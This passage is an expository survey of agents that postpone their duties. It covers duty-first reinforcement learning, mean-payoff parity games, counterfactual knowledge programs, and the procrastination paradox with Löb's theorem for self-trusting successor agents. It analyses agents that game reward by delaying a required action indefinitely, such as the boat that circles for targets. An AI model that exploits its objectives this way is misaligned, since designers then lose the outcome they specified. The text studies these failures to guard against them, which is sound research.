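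The duty takes priority over the reward. Let $\mathrm{BSat}_\sigma(q)$ be the probability that policy $\sigma$, starting in state $q$ of the product, takes accepting transitions infinitely often, and let $\mathrm{BSat}(q)$ be the highest such probability. The value of $q$ is then

$$\mathrm{Bval}(q) = \sup_\sigma\,\{\,\mathrm{value}_\sigma(q) : \mathrm{BSat}_\sigma(q) = \mathrm{BSat}(q)\,\},$$

where $\mathrm{value}_\sigma$ is the discounted reward. No amount of reward makes up for even a tiny loss in the probability of fulfilling the duty. The definition uses a supremum instead of a maximum because, as with the boxes, there may be no policy that attains it.

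If the transition probabilities are known, a near-optimal policy takes four steps to compute:

1. Find $\mathrm{BSat}(q)$ for every state, together with a positional "duty policy" that achieves it.
2. Delete every action that lowers this probability, and then every state with no actions left.
3. Solve the ordinary discounted problem on what remains. This gives a "reward policy".
4. Follow the reward policy for a while, and then switch to the duty policy.

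In the packing example, step 2 deletes nothing, since packing another box never prevents a later press. Step 3 returns the policy of packing forever, which breaks the duty, so the agent fulfills the duty only if it switches policies in step 4. Hahn and colleagues offer two ways to switch. The agent can switch after a fixed number of steps, once the remaining rewards are worth very little, or it can switch with a small probability at every step.

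With a fixed switch and $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot comes within 0.1 of the supremum after 44 boxes and within 0.01 after 66. Each further decimal place takes about 22 more boxes, or about 229 if $\gamma = 0.99$. If the robot instead switches with probability 0.001 after each box, on average it earns 9.91 and packs 1,000 boxes before it first presses. None of these delays is enormous, but their length depends on the tolerance the designer picks, and neither the duty nor the reward determines that tolerance.

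The switch is also permanent. After it, the robot presses the button at every step and packs nothing, because the duty policy ignores rewards. All the boxes after the 66th are together worth less than 0.01 in discounted reward, so losing them barely changes the total, but it would matter to a warehouse owner who wants boxes next month.

Hahn and colleagues compare the duty to a Ulysses contract, in which a person binds their later self, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the sirens. The comparison works for temptations that would make the duty less likely to be fulfilled, because step 2 deletes those actions, but it works less well for temptations that only delay the duty. In one use they suggest, a boat-racing game gives rewards for hitting targets, so a learning agent may go after targets and neglect the race. They propose adding the requirement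 that the boat eventually finishes. If the targets keep reappearing and give more reward than finishing does, the boat can still circle for any length of time before it crosses the line, and it collects more reward the longer it circles.

### Learning the two phases

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't carry out these steps directly. Hahn and colleagues therefore translate the problem into one with ordinary numerical rewards and no discounting, which standard Q-learning can solve. The translated world has two copies of every state, one for a reward phase and one for a duty phase. In the reward phase, the agent collects its usual rewards, and after each step with some probability it moves permanently to the duty phase. There it can earn only a single large reward $f$ for fulfilling the duty. A random exit on accepting transitions, explained later with reward translations,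 replaces the "infinitely often" condition.

The preprint gives the probability of moving between phases as one minus the discount factor in the caption of the diagram of the construction, but as the discount factor itself in the formal definition. The caption's version fits the purpose. If the reward phase continues with probability $\gamma$ after each step, the agent is still in it at step $i$ with probability $\gamma^{\,i-1}$, which is the weight that discounting gives to the $i$th reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the packing robot's reward phase is then worth 10, as it should be. With the formal definition's probabilities, it would be worth 1.11.

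The translated problem always has an optimal policy, because chance decides when the reward phase ends and the agent can't delay it. The robot packs during the reward phase and presses in the other. In the original world nothing forces the switch, so the robot follows its reward-phase policy for a fixed number of steps and then switches. If it instead switched at random, as in the translation, it would in effect discount the boxes twice, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ it would earn only 5.26.

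The reward $f$ for fulfilling the duty has to be large enough that the duty stays first. Hahn and colleagues derive a sufficient size from two quantities: the largest possible difference in discounted reward between two policies, and the gap between the best probability of fulfilling the duty and the next best that a positional policy achieves. This size grows with the difference and shrinks as the gap widens. If rewards can differ by 100 and the next-best policy fulfils the duty with probability 0.999 instead of 1, an $f$ of about 100,000 is sufficient. A designer who doesn't know the model doesn't know the gap, so in practice they have to tune $f$.

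### The office patrol

Hahn and colleagues tested the method on nine small tasks with a discount factor of 0.99. Three of the tasks take place in an office laid out on a grid, with four corner rooms, A to D.

In the patrol task, a robot receives a reward of 1 each time it completes a round of the four rooms. An electrical wire hangs across the direct path from A to B. The robot can reach B the long way, through D and C, and then retrace its steps, or it can try to fix the wire, with a one-in-five chance of permanently disabling itself. Discounted reward alone can favour the repair, because shorter rounds bring rewards sooner. Hahn and colleagues marked the completion of a round as accepting, so that patrolling forever took priority, and the robot learned to patrol by the safe route.

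In another task, the robot brings mail and coffee to an office. The delivery is the duty, and the rewards favour fetching the mail first so that the coffee doesn't get cold. A further task combines this preference with the wire. The table also includes *promises*, a small task in which an agent may receive an advance in return for promising to fulfil an obligation later.

| Task | States in the product | Payment $f$ | Training episodes | Learning time |
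|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol with the wire | 876 | 10 | 350,000 | 165 s |
| Mail and coffee | 1,248 | 100 | 200,000 | 77 s |
| Mail and coffee with the wire | 1,254 | 100 | 250,000 | 111 s |
| *Promises* | 16 | 10 | 3,000 | 0.7 s |

After training, Hahn and colleagues checked the learned values against the exact ones, which they could compute because the tasks are small. The check supports the translation, since Q-learning does find policies that put the duty first. For the office tasks, it needed high initial estimates to encourage the robot to explore.

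The patrol task barely tests postponement, because the robot is rewarded for the duty itself, completing a round, and gains nothing by putting it off. The conflict is between speed and the risk of destruction, and deleting risky actions resolves it. *Promises* is closer to the packing example, because the agent is rewarded before it delivers. The reported results don't include how long the agent goes between fulfilments of the duty in any of the tasks.

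### Averages and ever-longer delays

The packing robot puts off its duty because discounting makes distant presses cheap. One might therefore value all steps equally and maximise the long-run average reward, also called the mean payoff:

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i.$$

Researchers study this combination as mean-payoff parity games. A parity condition gives each state a number, its priority, and a run satisfies the condition if the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Assigning priority 0 to pressing and 1 to packing expresses $GF\,\textit{pressed}$. The player receives the average reward if the run satisfies the condition and $-\infty$ if it doesn't. An opponent may control some of the moves in these games, but the packing robot has no opponent.

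If the robot presses once after every $k$ boxes, its average reward is $k/(k+1)$, which is 0.5 for $k = 1$, 0.91 for $k = 10$ and 0.99 for $k = 99$. It can do better still by packing more boxes before each press: one box before the first, two before the second, and so on. After $m$ rounds it has taken $m(m+3)/2$ steps, of which $m$ were presses, so its average is $1 - 2/(m+3)$. This is 0.98 after 97 rounds and tends to 1. The robot still presses infinitely often, so it fulfils the duty and has the same long-run average as a robot that never presses.

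Unlike the discounted problem, this one has an optimal policy, but every optimal policy leaves the duty undone for longer and longer stretches. If the robot never packed more than $N$ boxes in a row, its average reward would be at most $N/(N+1)$, so an average of 1 requires arbitrarily long waits.

*Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) uses the same two-state example and generalises the growing rounds to every such game without an opponent. In round $i$, the player first makes the visit that the parity condition requires, then follows the policy with the best average for $i$ steps. The share of time spent on these visits tends to zero, so they do not lower the long-run average.

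*Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2011) shows that the construction also works in an uncertain world. The agent is in an end component whose lowest priority is even, so it can always get to a state that counts towards the duty. Suppose that getting there takes $k_i$ steps in round $i$. The agent then collects rewards for at least $i \cdot k_i \cdot \beta$ steps, where $\beta$ is the largest reward, and for longer if the average needs more time to settle. This brings the expected average of the round to within $2/i$ of the best average the agent could achieve with no duty. The time the robot stays away from the button therefore grows in proportion to the length of the trip there.

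Engineers can run into this problem even with a sensible reward. *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2009) considers the synthesis of an arbiter, a controller that grants clients access to a shared resource. The specification $G(\textit{request} \to F\,\textit{grant})$ allows an arbiter that issues grants all the time, even when no one has asked. A reward of 1 for every step without a grant discourages this. An arbiter that issues a grant every $k$ steps then averages $1 - 1/k$ per step, so a slower one always does better. Only an arbiter with infinite memory reaches the limit of 1, for instance one that answers requests only in steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.

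Bloem and colleagues also describe a reward for quick grants, which discourages postponement. If a request arrives at every second step, granting it immediately gives an average reward of 1, and granting it one step late gives an average of 1/2. A designer can rank the two rewards, with speed first and economy second. So whether the agent postpones its duty depends on whether it is rewarded for the time between fulfilments or for the fulfilments themselves.

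### Limiting the agent's memory

To make its waits grow forever, the robot has to keep track of how long the next one should be. A robot with finite memory can't do this, because the lengths have no upper limit. Suppose it has $m$ memory states and chooses its actions deterministically. If it packs more than $m$ boxes in a row, some memory state must occur twice, and from then on the robot repeats itself and never presses again. A robot that fulfils its duty therefore presses after at most $m$ boxes.

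Najib (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, calculated how the best average depends on memory in a game with the same structure. The best average is 1/2 without memory, 2/3 with two memory states, and 1 only with unbounded memory. An average of $1 - 1/b$ takes at least $b/2$ memory states, and $b$ states are enough. Najib also proved that, for a single average combined with any LTL goal, finite memory can guarantee any average strictly below the best that unbounded memory can guarantee, even against opponents.

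Finite memory thus brings back the problem from the discounted case. Averages can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, and a larger memory always allows a better policy. A best policy exists only if the designer also fixes the size of the memory. The robot then uses all of it, packing $m$ boxes before each press.

Limiting an agent to finite memory is weak protection in practice, because every real computer already has finite memory and counting uses very little of it. An average of 0.999 needs at least 500 memory states, which fit in nine bits. A 64-bit counter allows a wait of about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ steps. Finite memory does limit the wait, but that limit is unrelated to how long anyone is prepared to wait.

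In some problems the duty doesn't conflict with maximizing the average, for example when the robot's highest-reward route already passes the button. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that, within an end component of the kind described above, if any deterministic finite-memory policy fulfills the duty and achieves the best average, then so does one with no memory. Otherwise, doing both requires unbounded memory. They also give a polynomial-time test for whether such a memoryless policy exists, so a designer could find out beforehand whether a reward and a duty conflict.

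An agent can use randomness instead of a counter. In *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*, Dantam and Mayr (2026) studied agents that must satisfy a parity condition while keeping their average strictly *above* a threshold. In an MDP, an agent that may choose at random needs no memory for this, while a deterministic one may need a number of memory states exponential in the size of the MDP. If the packing robot has to average more than 0.99, for example, it can press with probability 0.005 at every step. Its average is then 0.995, and with probability 1 it presses infinitely often. If the robot must average *at least* 1, random pressing no longer works, and it needs infinite memory even with no opponent and no chance events.

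The random robot waits an average of 200 steps for a press, and this average doesn't grow over time. But about one wait in 150 lasts longer than 1,000 steps, and for any given limit, an infinite run will almost surely include a wait that exceeds it. The deterministic robot with $m$ memory states never waits longer than $m$ steps.

A designer can also reward the duty and require a minimum average reward. In an example from Najib, two warehouse robots carry pallets from two loading bays, each of which supplies its own production line. Each delivery earns 4 for the line it supplies, and each recovery from a blocked aisle subtracts 1 from both lines' rewards. The robots must serve both lines infinitely often and guarantee each line the same minimum average. If other traffic blocks the aisle whenever it can, alternating between the bays gives each line an average of 1/3, and no policy guarantees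 more. The robots need to remember only which bay they served last. They can't let the frequency of one line's deliveries fall to zero, because its average would then drop to zero or below. They can still occasionally make a line wait, for longer each time, as long as these waits are rare enough not to affect the average.

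## Agents that count on their own later action

The packing robot put off its duty because every delay earned it another box. An agent that gains nothing by waiting may still wait if it can predict its own behaviour, because it doesn't need to act now if it expects to act later. Its behaviour in turn depends on the prediction, so the two have to be consistent. Some agents can't make them consistent, and those that can may do so by predicting a later action and never taking it.

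### A sender that may skip if the message will arrive

Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, study a sender S that wants to get one bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver R over a line that may lose messages. In each round the sender either sends the bit or skips. The ordinary solution is to keep sending until an acknowledgement comes back. A more flexible program refers to what the sender knows. If $K_S\varphi$ means that S knows $\varphi$, and *recbit* means that R has received the bit, the program is

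$$\text{if } K_S(\textit{recbit}) \text{ then skip else send.}$$

Suppose now that the line loses nothing and that every message takes exactly five rounds. A sender that waits for an acknowledgement sends the bit ten times, because the reply needs five rounds as well. The program above reduces this to five, since after the fifth round the sender knows that the first copy has arrived. But a single copy would be enough, so it seems that the sender should stop as soon as it knows that the bit will arrive eventually:

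$$\text{if } K_S(F\,\textit{recbit}) \text{ then skip else send.}$$

No sender can follow this program, because of how Halpern and Moses define knowledge. A protocol is a rule that maps an agent's local state (its record of what it has observed and done) to an action. The agent knows $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ holds at every point, in every run the protocol can produce, where its local state is the same as it is now. Since the sender's own protocol produces all of these runs, the sender knows how it will behave. A protocol implements the program if evaluating the program's tests over the protocol's runs gives back that same protocol. This fixed-point condition can have one solution, several or none.

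Here it has none:

1. Suppose the protocol sends the bit in some round. The sender knows its protocol and knows that the line delivers everything, so it knows $F\,\textit{recbit}$.
2. The test therefore succeeds, and the program requires the sender to skip, in that round as in all the others. So the protocol can't ever send.
3. Suppose instead that the protocol never sends. Then the bit never arrives, the sender knows this, the test fails, and the program requires it to send.

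The sender should send exactly if it never sends. The mistake is easy to overlook. Halpern and Moses used the program in a draft of a textbook they wrote with Ronald Fagin and Moshe Vardi, and it took them several months to notice the problem. (Theories of intention have a relative of it, the Little Nell problem, in which a rescuer's plan to save someone convinces him that she is in no danger.)

One solution is to weaken the definition of knowledge so that the sender no longer knows its own protocol. Halpern and Moses mention work along these lines but prefer to change the test, because they think it doesn't express what the designer meant. The designer wanted the sender to skip if the bit would arrive *even if* the sender skipped.

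### Two meanings of "if"

Let $do(S, \textit{skip})$ be true when the sender skips in the next round. The obvious way to write the improved test is

$$K_S\bigl(do(S,\textit{skip}) \Rightarrow F\,\textit{recbit}\bigr).$$

The arrow is material implication, which is true whenever its first half is false. When the sender is about to send, it knows that $do(S,\textit{skip})$ is false. The implication is then true, so the test succeeds and the program requires the sender to skip. If the protocol never sends, the first half is true and the second false, so the test fails and the sender has to send. This is the same contradiction as before.

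Halpern and Moses therefore use counterfactual implication, written $>$, which comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. The statement $\varphi > \psi$ is true in a world if $\psi$ holds in the worlds most similar to it in which $\varphi$ holds. For example, the claim that a wet match would light if it were dry is true as a material implication just because the match is wet. As a counterfactual, it is true only if the match lights in the most similar worlds where it is dry, so it is false if the match is defective.

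Philosophers leave the meaning of "most similar" open, so Halpern and Moses had to define it for protocols. If the sender is going to skip sending, the most similar run is the actual one. If it is going to send, the most similar runs are those that match the actual one up to now, in which the sender then skips once and everyone follows the protocol afterwards.

These runs contain a step that the protocol forbids, which causes a technical problem. Once the set of possible runs includes such deviations, the sender can't be said to know that it follows its protocol. Halpern and Moses give every run a rank, 0 if it obeys the protocol and higher if it doesn't. The sender *believes* $\varphi$, written $B_S\varphi$, if $\varphi$ holds in the lowest-ranked runs that fit its local state. They proved that along runs of the protocol, belief in this sense agrees exactly with the old notion of knowledge,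 so the change costs nothing where nobody deviates. The repaired program is

$$\text{if } B_S\bigl(do(S,\textit{skip}) > F\,\textit{recbit}\bigr) \text{ then skip else send.}$$

The three tests give the following results in round 1, with a line that delivers everything.

| Test for skipping | Protocol that sends in round 1 only | Protocol that never sends |
|---|---|---|
| $K_S(F\,\textit{recbit})$ | Succeeds, so skip: contradiction | Fails, so send: contradiction |
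| $K_S(do(S,\textit{skip}) \Rightarrow F\,\textit{recbit})$ | Succeeds, so skip: contradiction | Fails, so send: contradiction |
| $B_S(do(S,\textit{skip}) > F\,\textit{recbit})$ | Fails, so send: consistent | Fails, so send: contradiction |

In the consistent case, the sender considers what would happen if it skipped round 1 and then followed its protocol. The protocol sends only in round 1, so the bit would never arrive, and the sender has to send. In later rounds the copy is already on its way, so the test succeeds and the sender skips. Halpern and Moses proved that every protocol that implements the program delivers the bit, and that the sender never sends more than one copy if the line delivers every message.

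### What the repaired program leaves open

The program doesn't determine when the sender sends. For example, a protocol might send the bit at time 1,000,000 and at no other time. Before then, the sender skips under the protocol and the bit still arrives in the actual run, so the test succeeds and the sender is right to skip. At time 1,000,000, skipping would mean that the bit never arrives, so the sender has to send. Halpern and Moses proved that the same holds for any sending time, and that the time may differ for the two values of the bit. The counterfactual test excludes endless postponement but allows any finite delay.

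The program also excludes some sensible protocols. Halpern and Moses compare a sender that sends "if the time is 0" with one that sends "if I have sent no message so far". Both send one copy in the first round, so an observer could never tell them apart. But if they failed to send in that round, the first would stay silent forever, while the second would send one round late. When the line delivers every message, only the first implements the program. Because the second would make up for a missed round, it doesn't need to send in the current one, and the program's test succeeds when it should fail.

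A variant of the program tests whether the receiver would eventually hold a correct belief about the bit, instead of whether it would receive the bit. The sender can then send nothing when the bit is 1. If messages arrive within five rounds and the protocol sends at time $k$ only when the bit is 0, a receiver that has heard nothing by time $k+5$ can conclude that the bit is 1. If every message eventually arrives but with no limit on the delay, the receiver can never tell a late message from one that was never sent, so the sender has to send the bit whether it is 0 or 1.

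The most instructive case is a line that may lose any finite number of copies but delivers at least one if the sender sends infinitely many. If the sender follows a fixed timetable with finitely many entries, the line may lose every copy, so after the last entry the test fails and the sender should send again. If the timetable has infinitely many entries, the sender can skip any one of them, because infinitely many copies remain and at least one will arrive. The test then succeeds at every entry, and the sender should never send. Therefore, no fixed timetable implements the program. Halpern and Moses compare this to washing the dishes, a task one can always safely leave for one more day.

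They found a protocol that works:

$$\text{if time} = 0 \text{ or the sender sent in the previous round, then send, else skip.}$$

In practice, this sender sends in every round, as it would if it followed the timetable that lists every round. But if it ever skipped a round, it would never send again. The line might then lose all of the finitely many copies already sent, so each copy is necessary. Similarly, someone who will never wash the dishes unless they do it today has a reason to do it today. Halpern and Moses add that a designer can install such a protocol in a machine, whereas people are unlikely to believe that skipping once would stop them from ever acting again.

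### The button and the trusted successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky described a closely related problem, the procrastination paradox, in a 2013 technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Fallenstein and Soares state it most clearly in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it keeps the same source code and faces the same situation at the next step. The agent reasons that if it doesn't press now, then at the next step it will either press or have found an argument that the button will get pressed even if it doesn't press then. The button gets pressed either way, so the agent concludes that it can wait. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses.

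The robot that only maximised its chance of success was indifferent between pressing and waiting. This agent has an argument that waiting is safe, which depends on trusting its own later reasoning.

Fallenstein and Soares worked out the argument for a particular design. The agent has a fallback action and a component called the suggester, which may propose a different action. A proposal must come with a formal proof that its expected utility is at least that of the fallback. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise. This is meant to ensure that a clever but unreliable suggester can only improve on a safe fallback. The agent may also rewrite itself, and "do nothing" counts as rewriting itself into an identical program.

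Let $T$ be the formal theory in which the agent checks proofs now, and $T'$ the theory its next version will use. Write $\Box_{T'}\varphi$ for "$T'$ proves $\varphi$". To rely on its next version, the agent needs a trust schema, which for every formula $\varphi$ gives

$$T \vdash \forall n:\ \Box_{T'}\,\varphi(n) \to \varphi(n).$$

In words, $T$ proves that whatever $T'$ proves is true.

In the button example, let pressing be the fallback, with utility 1, and let the agent keep the same theory, so $T = T'$. The utility of waiting is the utility of whatever the agent does next. Then:

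1. By its construction, the next version either presses or has a proof in $T$ that its action is at least as good as pressing.
2. By the trust schema, anything with a proof in $T$ is true. So the next action is at least as good as pressing in either case, which makes it worth 1.
3. Waiting is worth as much as the next action, so waiting is worth 1.

All three steps are provable in $T$. The suggester can therefore propose waiting, with a valid proof, at this step and every later one. If the agent always waits, the definition of the utility of waiting reduces to $EU(\textit{wait}) = EU(\textit{wait})$, which any number satisfies, like the earlier loop equation $V = V$. The proof gives the value 1, although the agent never presses the button.

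### Löb's theorem

The trust schema is too strong if $T = T'$, even though this only means that the agent doesn't change its standard of proof. With "0 = 1" in place of $\varphi$, the schema becomes "if $T$ proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which amounts to the claim that $T$ is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

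Martin Löb published a sharper theorem in 1955. If $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$", then $T$ proves $\varphi$. So a theory can prove that its own proofs of a claim are reliable only if it can prove the claim itself.

The proof uses a sentence $L$ that is equivalent, within $T$, to "if $T$ proves $L$, then $\varphi$". If $T$ proved $L$, it would also prove that it proves $L$, because a computer can check a proof mechanically. Together with $L$, this would yield a proof of $\varphi$. $T$ can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if $T$ proves $L$, then $T$ proves $\varphi$". Combined with the trust assumption, "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$", this gives "if $T$ proves $L$, then $\varphi$", which is equivalent to $L$. So $T$ proves $L$, hence also proves that it proves $L$, and therefore proves $\varphi$.

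For the button agent, let $\varphi$ be the claim that waiting is at least as good as pressing. Using the trust schema and Löb's theorem, the agent can prove $\varphi$ without any information about the button. An agent that trusts itself this completely could prove that every action is at least as good as its fallback, whatever the fallback is, so requiring such a proof would not rule out any action. Fallenstein and Soares note that this would make the fallback the worst of all possible policies.

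Suppose instead that both versions use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZFC is consistent, as mathematicians generally assume, it doesn't prove the trust schema for itself, so the agent can't use step 2 to show that waiting is safe. It falls back on pressing the button itself because it can't trust its next version to do so.

The agent also can't approve rewrites that are obviously safe, since approving them by the same route would require it to trust a successor with the same theory. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this drawback the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares regard the obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox, and they warn that any way of removing the obstacle must avoid bringing back the paradox. They argue that the same problem affects Gödel machines, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for programs that rewrite themselves once they can prove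 that the rewrite is an improvement.

With ZFC, the agent presses the button only because the designer made pressing the fallback. If the designer had made waiting the fallback, the agent would press only if the suggester happened to propose pressing.

### Trusting only claims about every time

An agent can trust its successor if the successor uses a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let each $T_{n+1}$ add to $T_n$ the axioms that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that starts with $T_7$ can approve a successor with $T_6$, and so on down, but after seven rewrites it reaches $T_0$ and can't justify another. Fallenstein and Soares don't find this satisfactory, but this limit is useful for the button. If each wait uses up one level, the agent can wait seven times, and then the version with $T_0$ has to press the button.

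Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had also found an infinite sequence of theories in which each one proves the next one sound. But agents that use these theories can leave the button unpressed forever. Let agent $n$ use the $n$th theory, $T_n$, and wait if $T_n$ proves that a later agent will press. $T_n$ proves that agent $n+1$ either presses or has a proof in $T_{n+1}$ that a later agent will. Since $T_n$ also proves that $T_{n+1}$ is sound, it proves that some agent after agent $n$ presses. So every agent waits, and nobody presses. Each theory is consistent but proves the false statement that a later agent will press. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI workshop, calls a design of this type Marcello's Waterfall and attributes its procrastination directly to its self-trust.

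Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, reports a more modest construction, found with Paul Christiano. Each theory consists of Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the natural numbers, and one additional axiom:

$$T_n = \mathrm{PA} + \bigl[\psi(n) \to \mathrm{Con}(T_{n+1})\bigr].$$

$\mathrm{Con}(T_{n+1})$ means that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent, and $\psi(n)$ means that $n$ is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. For any particular $n$, PA can settle $\psi(n)$ by checking. If ZFC is consistent, the check always succeeds, so each $T_n$ proves that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent. But PA can't prove $\psi(n)$ for all $n$ at once, because that would prove the consistency of ZFC, and this is why Löb's theorem doesn't rule out the sequence. The theories are sound, meaning that they prove only truths. Later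 theories prove no more than earlier ones, but they don't keep getting weaker like the sequence that starts from $T_7$, because their strength, by a standard mathematical measure, stops declining at some point.

Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it is enough for claims like "at every time $t$, the world is intact", provided a finite computation can check each time. If such a claim is false, it fails at some particular time, and PA can prove that it does because the check is finite. If $T_{n+1}$ also proved the claim, it would be inconsistent, since it includes PA. So if $T_{n+1}$ is consistent, any claim of this form that it proves is true, and $T_n$ can prove this. An agent that uses $T_n$ can therefore trust its successor's proofs that nothing bad ever happens.

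This doesn't work for "someone eventually presses the button". If that claim is false, no particular time shows it to be false, so a consistent theory could still wrongly prove it. Here, an agent can safely trust proofs of safety claims but not of liveness claims. With these theories, the agent can't conclude that someone will press the button merely because its successor has proved it, so it can't pass the job on indefinitely.

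Fallenstein and Soares noticed that comparisons of discounted reward can take the "at every time" form too. Let $u_t(a)$ be the utility at step $t$ after action $a$, between 0 and 1, let $f$ be the fallback, and let the weights $\gamma_t$ have a finite sum. The claim that $a$ is at least as good as $f$,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma_t\,u_t(a) \ \geq\ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma_t\,u_t(f),$$

is equivalent to the claim that for all $N$ and $M$,

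$$\sum_{t=0}^{N} \gamma_t\,u_t(a) + \sum_{t=N+1}^{\infty} \gamma_t \ \geq\ \sum_{t=0}^{M} \gamma_t\,u_t(f).$$

The left side is what $a$ has earned up to step $N$ plus the best possible result for all later steps. If the utilities, the weights and the sum of the weights are computable rational numbers, a finite calculation settles each instance.

For example, let $\gamma_t = 0.9^t$, and let the agent receive 1 when it presses and 0 at every other step. Pressing now earns 1. Suppose a theory proved that waiting forever is just as good. By step $N$ the waiting agent has earned nothing and can still earn at most $10 \times 0.9^{N+1}$. This bound is 1.09 for $N = 20$ and 0.98 for $N = 21$, so the false claim is refuted at $N = 21$. Without discounting, the waiting agent could still get the full utility of 1 at every $N$, so no finite calculation would count against the claim.

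Fallenstein and Soares only sketch how to rebuild their results on self-modification in this way, and they call the general problem open. *Vingean Reflection* finds the existing solutions unsatisfying, even though some of them avoid both the paradox and the obstacle. One complaint is that such an agent can't trust its own notes. If it proves something difficult, writes it down and looks it up a week later, it can conclude that it once proved the statement but not that the statement is true.

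### Probabilities instead of proofs

The informal argument about the button doesn't involve proofs, and changing how the agent reasons doesn't necessarily help. According to Fallenstein and Soares, a system by Christiano and colleagues that assigns probabilities to logical statements has almost the same problem. The simplest probabilistic version uses a reflective oracle.

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. jessicata (2015) explains in *Forum Digest* that each question has the form "is the probability that program $M$ returns 1 greater than $p$?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If it is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents paradoxes. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether it returns 1 with probability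 above one half, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, so the random answer is allowed.

Now take an endless line of agents, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each gets utility 1 if it or a later agent presses the button, and 0 otherwise. Let $a_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ presses, and let $b_i$ be the probability the oracle gives to "agent $i$ or a later one presses". Two rules connect them:

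- "Agent $i$ or a later one presses" is true if agent $i$ presses or if "agent $i+1$ or a later one presses" is true.
- Agent $i$ must press if $b_{i+1} < 1$, because pressing then improves its chances. If $b_{i+1} = 1$, it may do either.

Suppose $b_i < 1$ for some $i$. By the first rule $b_{i+1} \leq b_i$, so $b_{i+1} < 1$. By the second rule agent $i$ presses, which makes $b_i = 1$, a contradiction. Hence $b_i = 1$ for every $i$. The rules then allow each agent to press or wait, so it is consistent for every agent to wait while the oracle gives probability 1 to a later press.

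The first rule causes the problem because it links each agent's statement to the next agent's, and no rule requires the chain of statements to end in a press. The Bellman equation had extra solutions for the same reason. The true probabilities were its least solution, whereas the agents' rule for pressing forces the greatest solution here.

An agent could avoid the paradox by choosing all its future actions at once. "Never press" then has utility 0 and loses to any plan that includes a press. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that choose this way. They use a version of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. They note that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they prove that, under a fairness assumption, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.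 But they don't think powerful agents can realistically settle every future choice in one computation. An agent that chooses its later actions only when they come up has to trust a future self whose choices it can't yet predict.

For agents that decide one step at a time, Demski and colleagues need a further assumption to rule out coordination failures between the agent's own choices. For example, an agent must twice press a red or a green button, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, red is worth $5 and green nothing, so it presses red. Demski and colleagues call their assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good. Probabilistic reasoning removes Löb's objection to self-trust, but it doesn't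 by itself give the agent a reason to trust itself.

### Is the button problem a real one?

The most direct reply to the paradox is that the agent's argument is invalid. It shows that if the next agent is right to expect a press, so is this one, but this is an inductive step with no base case. The relation between an agent and its successor isn't well-founded, because the chain of successors never ends. When the relation is well-founded, the button gets pressed, as in the sequence from $T_7$ down to $T_0$, where the agent with $T_0$ is the base case.

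A comment on *Vingean Reflection* turns this into a requirement that, for every decision, some particular version of the agent must have done the checking rather than relying on another version. The commenter was responding to a puzzle in which an agent facing a hard decision sees an exact copy of itself take some action. The copy only takes actions it can prove safe, so it seems that the agent could save effort by imitating it. The commenter objects that an infallible predictor could then announce that the agent is about to take some arbitrary action. The agent would infer that the action must be safe and take it, though nobody had ever checked. The puzzle's author then added the condition that the copy must decide for itself, or at least belong to a well-founded chain of copies.

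This diagnosis seems right insofar as every version of the paradox above has the gap it describes, but a countdown has two limits as a repair. Research on self-trust began with the goal of agents that can approve successors without end, and a countdown rules that out. A countdown also guarantees a press but not a prompt one, since an agent that starts at $T_{1{,}000{,}000}$ may wait a million steps.

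Another reply is that real agents have only finitely many successors, so they can't postpone the press forever. If everyone knows that step $N$ is the last, the agent at step $N$ has to press. But the agent at step $N-1$ knows this and may wait, as may all the agents before it, so they can still delay the press until the last step. If the agents don't know when the end will come, waiting is risky, as it was with the button that might break. People who take the paradox seriously answer that the finiteness of the world is irrelevant. Even in an infinite setting, a person sees at once that the button will be pressed only if someone presses it, and a formal system that leaves this out hasn't captured how people reason. Sceptics find this less troubling, since so many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems.

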